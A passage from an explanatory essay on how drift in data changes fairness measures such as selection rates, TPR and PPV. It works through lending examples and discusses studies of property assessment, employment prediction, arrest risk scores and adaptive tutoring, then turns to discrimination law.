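The same fall in the mean opens a gap of 19 percentage points at a cut-off of 0 and less than 2 points at a cut-off of 2. For a small change in the mean, the selection rate changes by roughly the shift times the density of applicants at the cut-off, which is about 0.40 at a score of 0 but only 0.05 at a score of 2. Most applicants are already below the higher cut-off, so losing half a point doesn't change their result.

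But the higher cut-off produces the worse result if the lender compares the groups by dividing their selection rates instead of subtracting them. Group A keeps 62 per cent of its approvals at the lower cut-off and only 27 per cent at the higher one. For a scarce benefit, such as a place on a selective course, a difference of 1.7 points can mean that a group has lost most of its successful candidates.

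A rise in the mean gives the same distance as an equal fall but has the opposite effect, putting A ahead. At the cut-off of 2, the rise adds 4.4 points while the fall removes only 1.7, because the rise brings a denser part of the curve up to the cut-off.

Doubling the standard deviation is the largest of the three changes by distance, but at a cut-off of 0 it does not change the selection rate, because as many people cross the threshold upwards as downwards. At a cut-off of 2, A's selection rate rises sevenfold. At a cut-off of −1, it falls from 0.841 to 0.691. More spread in a group's scores therefore raises the group's selection rate when the lender selects few people and lowers it when the lender selects most.

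Even at a cut-off of 0, error rates can change while the groups' selection rates stay equal. Suppose the chance of repaying rises with the score along the cumulative normal curve, from 50 per cent at 0 to 84 per cent at 1. When A's standard deviation doubles, its base rate and selection rate both stay at 0.50, but its TPR rises from 0.75 to 0.85 and its FPR falls from 0.25 to 0.15. This is because more of A's applicants now have scores far from the cut-off, where the lender is more often right.

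*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives a similar example about searches. In one group the signals of guilt have a higher variance, so officers can more easily tell the guilty from the innocent. They search a smaller share of that group, because they can rule out more people, and more of their searches succeed. An auditor who compared search rates or success rates would conclude that officers discriminate against the other group. Both comparisons are misleading here because they are poor proxies for the threshold that officers apply.

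Movement around a central threshold can also escape anyone who watches only the pooled data. Motta, Li and colleagues, in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, simulate 2,000 loan applicants, half with incomes centred on 30 and half on 70. At first age has nothing to do with income, and the model learns to decide almost entirely by income. Then they make older applicants poorer on average and younger ones richer, while keeping the income distribution of all applicants together the same. With the model unchanged, approvals of people aged 40 and over fall from 0.578 to 0.361, and approvals of younger people rise from 0.519 to 0.723. Older minus younger, the gap goes from +0.059 to −0.362. (The small lead at the start is probably an accident of the sample, since age and income were independent.)

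This is not a pure covariate shift, because Motta and colleagues also make the correct decision depend on age after the change. That dependence affects the model's accuracy, which drops from 1.00 to 0.915, but not its approval rates, because a fixed model's approvals depend only on its inputs. The whole change in the gap therefore comes from the new relation between age and income.

### A ceiling on the change

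Chen and colleagues derived a bound for covariate shift, as they did for base-rate shift. For two groups,

later gap ≤ earlier gap + √(s_A × (1 − s_A) × V_A) + √(s_B × (1 − s_B) × V_B).

The gaps are absolute differences in selection rates, and s_A and s_B are the selection rates on the source data. V_A and V_B measure how much each group's characteristics have shifted. To find V_A, the lender gives each band a weight equal to its new share of group A divided by its old share, then takes the variance of the weights over the old applicants. If no band's share has changed, every weight is 1 and the variance is 0.

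For group A the weights are 1.5 for the low band, 0.9 for the middle and 0.6 for the high band. Their mean is 1, as it always must be, and their variance is (0.25 + 0.01 + 0.16)/3 = 0.14. The other factor is 0.667 × 0.333 = 0.222. Group B has not moved and contributes nothing, so the bound is

0 + √(0.222 × 0.14) = 0.176,

and the true change is 0.167.

The proof shows why the two are so close. The change in a group's selection rate is exactly the covariance between the weights and the decision, which is negative when the bands the lender rejects have grown. A covariance can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, and that product is the term in the bound. The bound therefore gives the change in the worst case, where the weights and the decision are perfectly correlated. In A they nearly are, with a correlation of −0.94 between weight and approval. But if 50 of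 A's applicants had dropped from the high band to the middle one instead, the bound would have been 0.192 and the true change zero.

The factor s × (1 − s) is largest when a group's selection rate is 0.5, and Chen and colleagues conclude that fairness is potentially most sensitive to drift there. For the normal scores with a mean shift of 0.5 in either direction, the bound is 0.266 at the cut-off of 0 and 0.079 at the cut-off of 2, so it reflects the effect of the cut-off. When the standard deviation doubles, the weights grow so fast in the tails that their variance is infinite. The bound then sets no limit on the change, even at the cut-off of 0, where the actual change is zero.

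An example from Chen and colleagues shows that the threshold's effect depends on how many people are near it, not on the selection rate itself. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and anyone less than a distance m below the threshold tries to improve, with a better chance of success the closer they are. The improvement is real, so a given score still predicts the same outcome. Half of those who try succeed, which raises the selection rate by m/2. The increase is the same for any threshold at least m from either end, because equally many people are near each one.

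If A's members can improve by up to 0.1 and B's cannot improve, two initially equal selection rates end up 0.05 apart. The published formula for this case gives a ceiling of 0.017 at a threshold of 0.5, which is less than the true gap. The formula omits the square root in the general theorem, and restoring it raises the ceiling to 0.129. Chen and colleagues also infer from the formula that a threshold far from 0.5 leads to a smaller change. In this model, such a threshold lowers the ceiling but not the gap.

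Chen and colleagues tested the general bound on their census records by training classifiers in one American state and applying them in another. The characteristics shifted much more between states than the income label did, with scores of 0.027 to 0.255 for the four that shifted most and 0.0001 for the label, so covariate shift was a reasonable approximation. They report that the demographic-parity bound was useful only for some choices of thresholds. A separate bound for equal opportunity worked better. It overestimated the disparity, as an upper bound should, and came closest for accurate classifiers. This bound has no simple formula, because covariate shift changes both the number of repayers who get loans and the total number of repayers. Chen and colleagues express it in terms of angles between functions and acknowledge that the result is hard to interpret.

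Any such bound also needs a limit on future drift, which cannot be determined from the training data. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, give the example of a model that predicts a number from one characteristic and the person's group. The characteristic averages 0 in one group and 1 in the other, so the modeller subtracts a constant for the second group to make the average predictions equal. If the characteristic later rises by γ in the second group only, the gap between the average predictions becomes γ times the weight the model gives the characteristic. The gap therefore has no limit unless γ is limited.

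Singh and colleagues describe this as measurement error in one group, but in their equations the outcome depends on the shifted characteristic. The relationship between the two therefore stays the same, which makes the example a true covariate shift. If only the recorded value had changed, as when a form starts to understate one group's income, the same recorded value would predict a different outcome, which is concept shift.

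Later work keeps the worst-case approach but measures drift in other ways. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) audits group fairness under shifts measured by Wasserstein distance. In its simplest version, this distance is the least that people's scores would have to move, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one. For the normal scores, it is 0.5 when the mean moves by 0.5 and about 0.8 when the standard deviation doubles, so it stays finite even where the variance of the weights is infinite. The auditor still has to decide how much drift to allow for.

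### When the training data cover only part of one group

So far we have assumed that the lender knows the repayment rate in every band. A real model has to learn these rates from past applicants, which creates a further risk for a group if the training data cover only part of its range. Havaldar and colleagues say that asymmetric covariate shift, where only one group's characteristics change, arises when the training data include only a few, similar people from the smaller group and the model is later applied to a wider range of them.

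Suppose the lender's records contain hardly anyone from A in the low band, because A's poorer members used to borrow elsewhere. The lender has to guess how often such people repay, and the obvious guess is B's rate of 20 per cent. This guess can be wrong even under covariate shift, which means only that A's true rate in that band has not changed over time. The rate may still differ from B's, and the model may not have learned it. If A's true rate is 60 per cent, the lender wrongly rejects six in ten of A's low-band applicants. This affects few people while almost nobody from A applies from the low band, but once half of A's 300 applicants do, the lender turns down 90 people who would have repaid their loans.

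Havaldar and colleagues show that a common way of making models fair can lead to this mistake. When outcomes for the new people are not yet known, a developer can transform the characteristics until the two groups look alike in the new data, then train a classifier on the transformed training data. But if only A has moved, almost all the training examples in the region where the groups now overlap come from B. The classifier learns B's outcomes there and applies them to A. Its error stays small in B, but in A it is roughly the share of people for whom the two groups' best rules would give different decisions. Matching the groups more closely does not reduce that error.

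They ran experiments on four public datasets covering income, heart arrhythmia, drug use and crime in American communities. To create a shift, they ordered all records along the line on which the records differ most and put those from one end into the test set more often. In the asymmetric version, they did this to only one group and split the other at random. The models had access to 50 test records without outcomes, and each result is an average over 50 runs.

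Every method tested had a lower error rate when only one group shifted than when both did, but equalized odds worsened more. This is plausible because some of the damage to one group can offset damage to the other in the gap only when both shift. A lender who tracks only overall accuracy would therefore be less worried when one group shifts, even though the gap grows more in that case.

They also compared their own training method, which uses the unlabelled records, with matching the groups alone. With the shift in one group, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.076 to 0.006 on the drug data, but only from 0.080 to 0.071 on the arrhythmia data. The runs varied enough that the second difference could be chance. The first is too large for that, but it may have come from a model that gave nearly everyone the same answer, which would leave almost no gap in TPR or FPR. Such a model would also fit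 the method's error rate on the drug data, which was 32 per cent and hardly varied between runs.

The four datasets are also small. The largest has about 2,200 records, and the arrhythmia data have 452, with 279 characteristics each. Havaldar and colleagues created the shifts by choosing records according to their characteristics, so the relationship between characteristics and outcome stayed the same. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a one-sided covariate shift can harm equalized odds while accuracy holds up fairly well, but they don't show how often shifts of this size occur in practice.

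## What happens when the same characteristics come to predict different outcomes in one group?

Suppose this time that group A's applicants look exactly as they always did, with a third in each band, but repay less often. Rents may have risen faster where they live, for example, and the lender's records don't include rent. The chance of repaying falls from 20 to 10 per cent in A's low band, from 50 to 30 in the middle band and from 80 to 60 in the high band. Nothing changes for group B. This is a concept shift in A alone, and A's 300 applicants now divide like this:

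| | Low | Middle | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repayers | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| A, defaulters | 90 | 70 | 40 | 200 |

The next table adds one measure, the false omission rate, which is the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid.

| Measure | A before, and B throughout | A after | Gap after (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.333 | −0.167 |
| Selection rate | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
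| TPR | 0.867 | 0.90 | +0.033 |
| FPR | 0.467 | 0.55 | +0.083 |
| PPV | 0.65 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| False omission rate | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Overall error rate | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |

A's selection rate stays the same because its applicants are in the same bands as before. Demographic parity therefore still holds, although 110 of A's 200 borrowers now default instead of 70.

A's TPR even improves, so a lender who checked only equal opportunity would find A three points ahead of B while most of A's borrowers were failing to repay. TPR rises because the chance of repaying has halved in the low band but fallen by only a quarter in the high band, so a larger share of the remaining repayers are in bands that the lender approves. If the chance had fallen by the same proportion in every band, TPR would have stayed at 0.867. If it had fallen only in the upper bands, to 30 and 40 per cent, TPR would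 have dropped to 0.778. The direction of the TPR gap therefore depends on which bands the change is concentrated in, whereas PPV falls whenever approved applicants become less likely to repay.

The shift can also go in the other direction. If A's chances of repaying rise to 40, 70 and 90 per cent, PPV rises to 0.80, but TPR falls to 0.80 and the false omission rate doubles to 0.40. The lender now turns away 40 people in A who would have repaid, instead of 20, because it still rejects the low band even though that band has become less risky.

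### Why only outcomes reveal the change

The lender cannot detect concept shift from anything it records at the time of the decision. A's applications, scores and approvals all have the same distribution as before, so comparing old and new applications would not reveal the change, however many the lender collected. The lender has to wait for loans to fall due, and even then it learns only the outcomes of borrowers. It would eventually see A's default rate rise from 35 to 55 per cent. If A's applicants had become safer instead, it would see fewer defaults but would not learn that 20 more of the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

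Even a lender that sees every outcome could miss the change if it pools the groups. Salazar and colleagues tested this with artificial drift in federated learning, where several institutions train a shared model without exchanging their data. In one test, which used handwritten digits, they made one group a tenth the size of the other and inverted the colours of its images. At certain points they also swapped the labels of two digits in that group only. A model trained with a standard method was still right 95 per cent of the time on average, but its accuracy in the worse-served group was only 84 per cent of its accuracy in the other.

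A second method, which starts a new model when the overall error jumps, raised that ratio only to 86 per cent. When the method tracked each group's error separately, the ratio reached 92 per cent, and overall accuracy fell by just one point. Swapping labels is a much more abrupt change than most lenders will face, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large real gaps are.

### An employment service in the pandemic

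*How Differential Robustness Creates Disparate Impact* (Wan, Zejnilović and Lavado, 2023) studied a model that helped counsellors at a public employment service in Portugal judge who was likely to stay unemployed for a year or longer. The model used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and was trained on data from earlier years. Its pilot ran from October 2019 to June 2020, so the COVID-19 pandemic began in the middle of it.

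A positive prediction here means a predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and it can bring someone extra help. The serious mistake is a negative prediction for someone who then stays unemployed. The table shows how many people with a negative prediction later became long-term unemployed.

| Group | Registered before the pandemic | Registered after it began | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-EU/EEA nationals | 0.397 | 0.790 | 0.393 |
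| Portuguese nationals | 0.375 | 0.696 | 0.321 |
| Service workers | 0.381 | 0.781 | 0.400 |
| Industry workers | 0.343 | 0.474 | 0.131 |
| Everyone | 0.375 | 0.713 | 0.338 |

Wan and colleagues report P(Y=1 | negative prediction), the share of people with a negative prediction who were in fact long-term unemployed. They call this the false negative rate, but it is the false omission rate. The false negative rate usually means the share of the long-term unemployed whom the model missed, or 1 − TPR. The model got much worse for everyone, but the gap between non-EU/EEA and Portuguese nationals also grew from 2 to 9 percentage points, and the gap between service and industry workers grew from 4 to 31.

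The mix of people registering could also have changed, which would be covariate shift. To allow for this, they ran regressions on the 32,610 people with negative predictions, comparing people with the same risk score from the model. The rise was still 7.1 points larger for non-EU/EEA nationals than for everyone else, and 8.5 points larger for service workers. For industry workers it was 17.8 points smaller. They conclude that the pandemic changed the link between characteristics and unemployment more for some groups than for others.

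That conclusion is plausible, especially for service workers, since tourism was among the industries hit hardest. But a base-rate shift would also raise the chance of long-term unemployment at any given score, so the regressions can't rule one out. The regressions also treat nationality and occupation separately. If foreign workers were more likely to work in tourism, the nationality gap could partly be an occupational gap. And someone who registered in late 2019 spent much of the following year in the pandemic, so the "before" figures are probably too high, which would make the true rise larger.

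### House values that stay fixed while prices move

In 2019, nobody could have predicted which workers the employment service's model would soon fail, but the direction of drift is easier to predict for property tax. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studies Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago. The county's assessor estimates the value of each home, and the owner pays tax in proportion to that estimate. The assessor revalues only a third of the county each year, so an estimate normally stays in force for three years while the home's market price changes. The study compares cheap and expensive neighbourhoods, not demographic groups, but the mechanism is the same as in the lender's case, because homes with the same recorded characteristics receive the same valuation but have different outcomes.

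Fairness here depends on the ratio of assessed value to sale price, which should be the same for cheap and expensive homes. While the assessed value stays fixed,

change in log(assessed value / price) = −(change in log(price)).

If assessments stay the same while prices rise by 90 per cent in cheap neighbourhoods and 25 per cent in expensive ones, the ratio of assessment to price falls by 47 per cent in the first and 20 per cent in the second. Knowing which prices are rising faster is therefore enough to predict which way the gap will move, whatever the valuation model. If cheap homes start out over-assessed, as they did in Cook County, faster growth in their prices reduces the unfairness. Liu cites earlier research on the opposite case in Detroit, where assessments came to weigh much more heavily on cheap homes after market values fell faster than the assessments did.

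Liu measures the unfairness as the slope of the log ratio against the log sale price. A slope of zero means equal treatment. In 2017 the slope in the county's southern suburbs was −0.46, so a home that sold for twice as much as another had a ratio about 27 per cent lower. Over the next five years, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of the southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The slope moved to −0.38 while the 2017 values were still in force.

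That is a modest change for such unequal price growth. Much of the slope comes from differences within neighbourhoods, where it is steep partly for a mechanical reason. A home that happens to sell for an unusually high price will have a low ratio even if the assessor valued it correctly. Between neighbourhoods the effect of the market is much clearer. That slope went from −0.23 in 2017 to −0.05 in 2020 under fixed values, and after a revaluation that added 0.03 it reached +0.05 by 2022. (Some of this may reflect which homes sold in each year.)

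The drift matters for judging new models as well as old ones. Cook County used to value homes with a separate linear regression for each township, followed by undocumented manual adjustments. It then switched, one region at a time, to a single system that used gradient-boosted decision trees and richer data. Liu compared the change in each region's slope with the change over the same quarters in one or both of the other two regions.

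| Region and year | Slope before | Effect of the new values on the slope | Average valuation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | −0.43 | +0.216 | fell from 40.0 to 28.0 per cent |
| Northern suburbs, 2022 | about −0.22 | +0.042 | fell from 17.1 to 15.9 per cent |
| Southern suburbs, 2023 | −0.39 | +0.007 | stayed at about 26.7 per cent |

In Chicago, the new system removed about half of the unfairness. The statistical evidence is limited because there are only three regions, and the p-value is 0.03 or 0.08 depending on whether Liu controls for neighbourhood racial composition. Chicago's 2021 values also included an extra adjustment designed to flatten the slope, but the 2024 revaluation produced about 70% of the improvement without it. The northern suburbs had little error left to remove.

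Liu gives two reasons why the southern suburbs did not improve, even though they had once been as unfair as Chicago. First, the market had already removed the unfairness between neighbourhoods. Second, the boom in the cheapest neighbourhoods ended just as the new values took effect. Prices there grew by 24 per cent in 2021 and 19 per cent in 2022, but by only 4 per cent in 2023, less than in the most expensive neighbourhoods. The new values were therefore too high where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago, where prices were still rising faster in cheap neighbourhoods than in expensive ones, the same system set values too low in the fastest-rising places, which helped to reduce the unfairness. The regions' different starting points and these errors in the new values each explain about half of the difference between the two regions in how the between-neighbourhood slope changed.

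A single comparison of a new model with the old one can therefore mistake a change in the market, whether good or bad, for an effect of the model. Liu's evidence is stronger for the first reason, because the fixed values rule out any contribution from the model, than for the second, which rests on a correlation across neighbourhoods. The northern suburbs showed the same correlation in 2022, but the new values there were not tilted against cheap neighbourhoods, perhaps because price growth varied only half as much between neighbourhoods.

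Liu's clearest evidence of drift under fixed values concerns price, and the results for race are harder to interpret. In 2018 and 2019, Chicago neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had higher assessment ratios, as expected given that homes there tend to be cheaper. Among homes of equal price, however, those neighbourhoods had lower ratios, probably because the old model pulled each home's value toward a low neighbourhood average. The 2021 revaluation weakened the relationship at equal prices by about a third, but the estimate is imprecise, and smaller changes in the same direction followed most of the suburban revaluations.

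### Arrest predictions for a later generation

Criminal risk scores can stay in use for many years. New York City used one from 2003 until 2020 to predict who would miss a court date. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) tested what can go wrong over such a period, using data on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s. Arrests in the city had fallen steeply between the two groups.

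To check the predictions, they regressed actual arrests on predicted probabilities. A slope of 1 means that the predictions are right on average, and a slope of 0.5 means that they are twice as high as they should be. A model with six well-known risk factors, including sex, race, self-control and family poverty, had a slope of 0.97 for the older cohort and 0.53 for the younger one, so it overpredicted the younger cohort's arrests by 89 per cent. A model with 35 factors overpredicted them by 56 per cent. These are the six-factor model's results by race, with the last column calculated from the slopes:

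| Group | Slope, older cohort | Slope, younger cohort | Overprediction, younger cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and other | 1.00 | 0.45 | 122 per cent |
| Black | 0.95 | 0.60 | 67 per cent |
| Latino | 1.00 | 0.49 | 104 per cent |

Montana and colleagues emphasise that the model overpredicts in every group, and conclude that this "cohort bias" is distinct from racial bias. In proportion, the drift was largest for white people and smallest for black people, but the sample is small once split by race and cohort, so chance could explain the differences. An earlier analysis of the Chicago data, *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021), found no significant interaction between cohort and race.

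The ranking of groups by overprediction may also depend on whether the error is measured as a ratio or a difference. Sampson, who worked on both studies, wrote in Vital City in 2026 that arrest rates fell most between the cohorts for the most disadvantaged, particularly poor black youth. This can be true even if the proportional overprediction is smallest for black people. Suppose the model gives one group an average risk of 50 per cent and another 30 per cent, with slopes of 0.60 and 0.45. The true rates are 30 and 13.5 per cent, so the model is too high by 20 points in the first group and 16.5 in the second. The first group's proportional error is smaller, but a court that acts on absolute risk would overestimate that group's risk by more.

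Arrests fell generally between the older and younger cohorts, but several risk factors also came to predict arrest differently, as Montana and colleagues found when they fitted the same model to each cohort. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver predicted a lower risk of arrest in the older cohort and a higher risk in the younger. Being Latino predicted a higher risk in the older cohort and made almost no difference in the younger, though the evidence for that change is weaker (p = 0.075). The coefficient for being black barely changed. Because some coefficients changed and others did not, lowering every prediction by the same amount would not have repaired the model.

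Arrests can fall without an equal fall in crime. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that attributed the cohort differences about equally to changes in behaviour and in policing. For a model that predicts arrest, a change in policing counts as concept shift just as a change in behaviour does.

### When the system causes the drift

In all these cases the world changed for reasons unrelated to the model, but a model's decisions can also change the people it assesses. Sampson warns in Vital City that an inflated risk score can lead to someone being denied bail, a job or a flat, and that this can push the person toward the behaviour the score predicted.

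In *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) simulated a loop of this kind in tutoring software. The tutor estimates a learner's ability from graded answers, sets an exercise of matching difficulty, grades the answer and updates its estimate. Learners improve most when the difficulty is close to their true ability. The 10,000 artificial learners all start with the same distribution of ability, averaging 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but for a fifth of them the grader marks 5 per cent of correct answers as wrong, as a language model might if it mistook imperfect English for a lack of understanding.

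At first this is only a measurement error, and its rate never changes. But the tutor underestimates the affected learners and gives them easier exercises, so they learn less. After 100 exercises their ability averages 0.884, compared with 0.922 for everyone else. The tutor estimates 0.593 for the affected learners and 0.682 for the others, a gap of 0.089, of which 0.038 now reflects a true difference in ability. An auditor who compared estimates with true ability only at the end would treat this part as accurate, although the tutor had created it.

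Kamalov and colleagues also prove a threshold result for a simplified version, in which learners improve only if an exercise is within a fixed distance of their ability. The tutor aims for a target rate of correct answers, p*. If the grader rejects a share ε of correct answers, the tutor sees its target rate only when the learner's true success rate is

p*/(1 − ε),

so it has to set easier exercises. With a small ε the learner still improves. Once ε passes a critical value, about 4 per cent with their default settings, the exercises are too easy to teach anything and ability declines. In the full simulation learning tapers off gradually, so there is no sudden break, but the damage does accelerate. The ability gap is 0.006 when ε is 1 per cent, 0.038 at 5 per cent and 0.147 at 15 per cent.

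These numbers depend heavily on the design of the tutor. When Kamalov and colleagues used a neural network to estimate ability, the tutor still underestimated the affected group and gave it easier work. At an error rate of 5 per cent, however, the group learned as much as the others. With the default settings, a gap in ability appeared only at about 15 per cent.

There is little evidence for the 5 per cent rate, which comes from a test of three small open-weight language models on 40 correct answers, each written once in standard English and once with typical second-language errors. One model rejected two of the second-language versions, and the other two rejected none. All three models' average confidence that the answers were correct was slightly lower for the second-language versions, but the difference was statistically significant for only one model. Kamalov and colleagues acknowledge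 that nobody has yet shown the loop operating in a real classroom, where a teacher might notice that a student's exercises are too easy.

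## When does unequal drift harm the disadvantaged group, and when the advantaged one?

In most of the lending examples so far, the gap went against group A, but only because A's applicants became poorer or less likely to repay. Other shifts can produce a gap against group B in the same way. From here on, A is the historically disadvantaged group and B the advantaged one. Which group loses depends on how each moves relative to the threshold, whether the positive decision is a benefit or a burden, the gap before the drift, and how the gap is measured.

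### Which way each group moves

This example starts again with each group's 300 applicants spread evenly over the three bands. Then 15 of B's applicants drop from the middle band to the low one, and 60 of A's change bands. A has drifted four times as far as B by total variation distance (0.20 against 0.05), but the result depends on which bands A's 60 applicants move to.

| Move of 60 applicants in A | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | Gap (A − B) |
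|---|---|---|---|
| Middle to low | 0.467 | 0.617 | −0.15 |
| Middle to high | 0.667 | 0.617 | +0.05 |
| Low to middle | 0.867 | 0.617 | +0.25 |

In the last two rows B loses, although A's data changed far more. When A's applicants move from middle to high, their drift doesn't affect approvals, and the whole gap comes from 15 people in B. A distance has no sign, so a lender can't use it to predict which group will fall behind. Deho and colleagues also found on real data that the group that had drifted more was not always the one that fell behind.

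### When the positive decision is a burden

Suppose a bank sorts suspicious payments into the same three bands, and a positive decision freezes the customer's account. The gaps below come from the earlier covariate shift, which left half of group A in the low band.

| Measure | Gap (A − B) | If the decision is a loan | If the decision is a frozen account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | −0.167 | Fewer people in A get a loan | Fewer people in A lose access to their money |
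| TPR | −0.111 | More of A's repayers go without | More of A's fraudsters escape |
| FPR | −0.145 | Fewer of A's defaulters get a loan | Fewer innocent people in A have their accounts frozen |

The numbers are the same in both cases, but the drift that cost A a quarter of its loans now spares A's innocent customers. (If the fraudsters mostly rob people in their own group, the lower TPR still harms A.)

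Wang, Saxena and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams*, call the desirable outcome the "favourable" label and give a loan and bail as examples. Sometimes whether a prediction is favourable depends only on how it is used. In the Portuguese employment service, a flag could bring someone extra help. If an office used the same flag to withdraw help from people who seemed unlikely to find work, the group with more flags would be worse off.

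### The earlier gap and the choice of measure

The same drift can widen or narrow a gap, depending on where the groups start. Under the lender's original rule, a ten-point rise in A's base rate adds four points to A's selection rate. This leaves B four points behind if the groups' selection rates start out equal, but halves the gap if A starts eight points behind.

Including past decisions in the gap can also hide which group is behind now. Wang and colleagues calculate the selection-rate gap from all decisions since the start, then average the result with the previous figure. Suppose the monthly gap is −0.08 for ten months, then becomes +0.08 because the groups swap base rates. With the same number of applicants each month, the gap over all decisions is still −0.027 five months after the swap, which wrongly suggests that A is behind instead of B. The gap reaches zero only ten months after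 the swap, and the averaging delays it further.

Which group appears worse off depends on the measure, even when the data and the decisions are the same. After the concept shift that made A's applicants less likely to repay, the two groups have equal selection rates, but A has a higher TPR and a higher overall error rate. A's lower PPV could count as an advantage or a harm. People in A get loans with a lower chance of repaying than borrowers in B, which someone in B might call leniency towards A. But more than half of A's borrowers default, and a default can ruin a person's credit record.

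Deho and colleagues calculate gaps as unprivileged minus privileged and treat every negative result as unfair to the unprivileged group. That works for the selection rate when the positive decision is a benefit, but not for the error rate, where lower is better. In one test, on students in an Australian university course grouped by citizenship, the error-rate gap was −0.06 before the pandemic and +0.07 during it. They describe the model as biased against the unprivileged group before the pandemic and in its favour during it. By their own formula, the unprivileged group had the lower error rate before the pandemic and the higher one during it.

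### A correction that overshoots

So far the lender has applied one rule to everyone. Now suppose it notices a gap in approval rates and corrects it. The base rates are 0.40 in A and 0.60 in B, so the original rule approves 0.627 of A and 0.707 of B. To equalise these rates, the lender approves 24 of the 112 applicants in A's low band (21.4 per cent) by lottery, which raises A's approvals from 188 to 212, the same as B's.

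Later, both base rates become 0.50, but the lender keeps the lottery. A's low band now holds 100 people, of whom about 21 get loans, so the lender approves about 221 applicants from A and 200 from B.

| Measure | A at 0.40 | B at 0.60 | Gap before | A at 0.50 | B at 0.50 | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | 0.738 | 0.667 | +0.071 |
| TPR | 0.895 | 0.867 | +0.029 | 0.895 | 0.867 | +0.029 |
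| FPR | 0.581 | 0.467 | +0.114 | 0.581 | 0.467 | +0.114 |
| PPV | 0.507 | 0.736 | −0.229 | 0.606 | 0.65 | −0.044 |
| Chance of repaying in the low band | 0.143 | 0.273 | −0.130 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

B is now selected at a lower rate than A. Both base rates moved by ten points, so a lender comparing only the size of the drift would have seen no difference between the groups. B's fall accounts for four points of the gap in selection rates, and A's rise accounts for three.

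The correction overshoots because the groups converged. If they had moved further apart, to 0.35 and 0.65, the lottery would have been too small and A would have been 3.6 points behind. Except by rare coincidence, a fixed correction for selection rates works only at the base rates the lender designed it for.

The lottery also breaks equalized odds from its first day, and because this is a base-rate shift, the gaps in TPR and FPR do not change afterwards. The last row of the table shows that B's low-band applicants have a stronger complaint before the drift than after it. Before the drift, the lender rejected all of them, although 27 per cent would have repaid, but approved some of A's low-band applicants, of whom 14 per cent would have repaid. After the drift, the two low bands are equally risky. The drift therefore creates the unfairness to B if we measure it by selection rate, but reduces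 it if we measure it by the risk the lender accepts at the margin.

### What "reverse discrimination" means in technical papers

Computer scientists sometimes call such a result "reverse discrimination", though they don't all mean the same thing. Deho and colleagues appear to mean unfairness towards the privileged group, which they define as one with a historical advantage, such as a racial majority. By that definition, the lender's gap becomes reverse discrimination only when the base rates converge. A gap that no correction caused would also count, for example if 60 of A's applicants moved up from the low band to the middle one.

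Wang and colleagues use the term for cases where people who don't merit the positive decision receive it anyway. They warn that demographic parity can lead to this because it ignores true outcomes. In the lottery, for example, about 21 of the 24 extra loans go to people who will default. But this definition is very broad, as the original rule also approved many defaulters in both groups. They propose measuring equal opportunity as well, which doesn't quite fit the problem because TPR counts only people who merit the positive decision. In the lending example, the FPR gap of +0.114 shows the undeserved approvals much more clearly than the TPR gap of +0.029.

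Other researchers use the term for over-correction, which means removing a difference that has an acceptable explanation. If women in a dataset earn less than men partly because they work fewer hours, equal average pay would mean paying men less per hour than women. By this definition, the lottery discriminated against B from the start, because the original eight-point gap came entirely from the mix of bands. However, people may disagree about which explanations are acceptable. Women may work fewer hours because they do more unpaid care, and A's applicants may be in lower bands because employers have treated them badly.

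### From a statistical gap to discrimination in law

A fairness gap can open even when nobody treats anyone differently. Courts, however, mainly ask whether someone treated a person worse because of a protected characteristic, and whether a neutral rule that burdens one group has a good enough justification.

In the United States, members of an advantaged group can bring the first kind of claim on the same terms as anyone else. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that required stronger evidence from majority-group plaintiffs in employment cases, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. The statute, Title VII, protects "any individual", as Oyez's case summary explains. *Ames* was about the treatment of one person, so it doesn't make a gap against B a violation. The lender's lottery is more open to legal challenge if A is a race or a sex,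 because it decides individual applications by group. Lending comes under a different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Special credit programmes once gave lenders some room to decide by group, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's April 2026 rule bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for them, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

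The second kind of claim, disparate impact, concerns practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. Federal agencies have been abandoning it. The CFPB rule states that the credit statute does not recognise such liability. GAO's review for Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date and reports the bureau's view that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association challenged the rule in court on 29 October. The Supreme Court has read the employment and housing statutes to allow disparate-impact claims, and an agency cannot undo that by changing its own rules. European Union law has a similar concept,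 indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Intent is not required, so a lender whose unchanged threshold came to exclude more of one ethnic group might have to justify keeping it.

### Is every gap that drift opens unfair?

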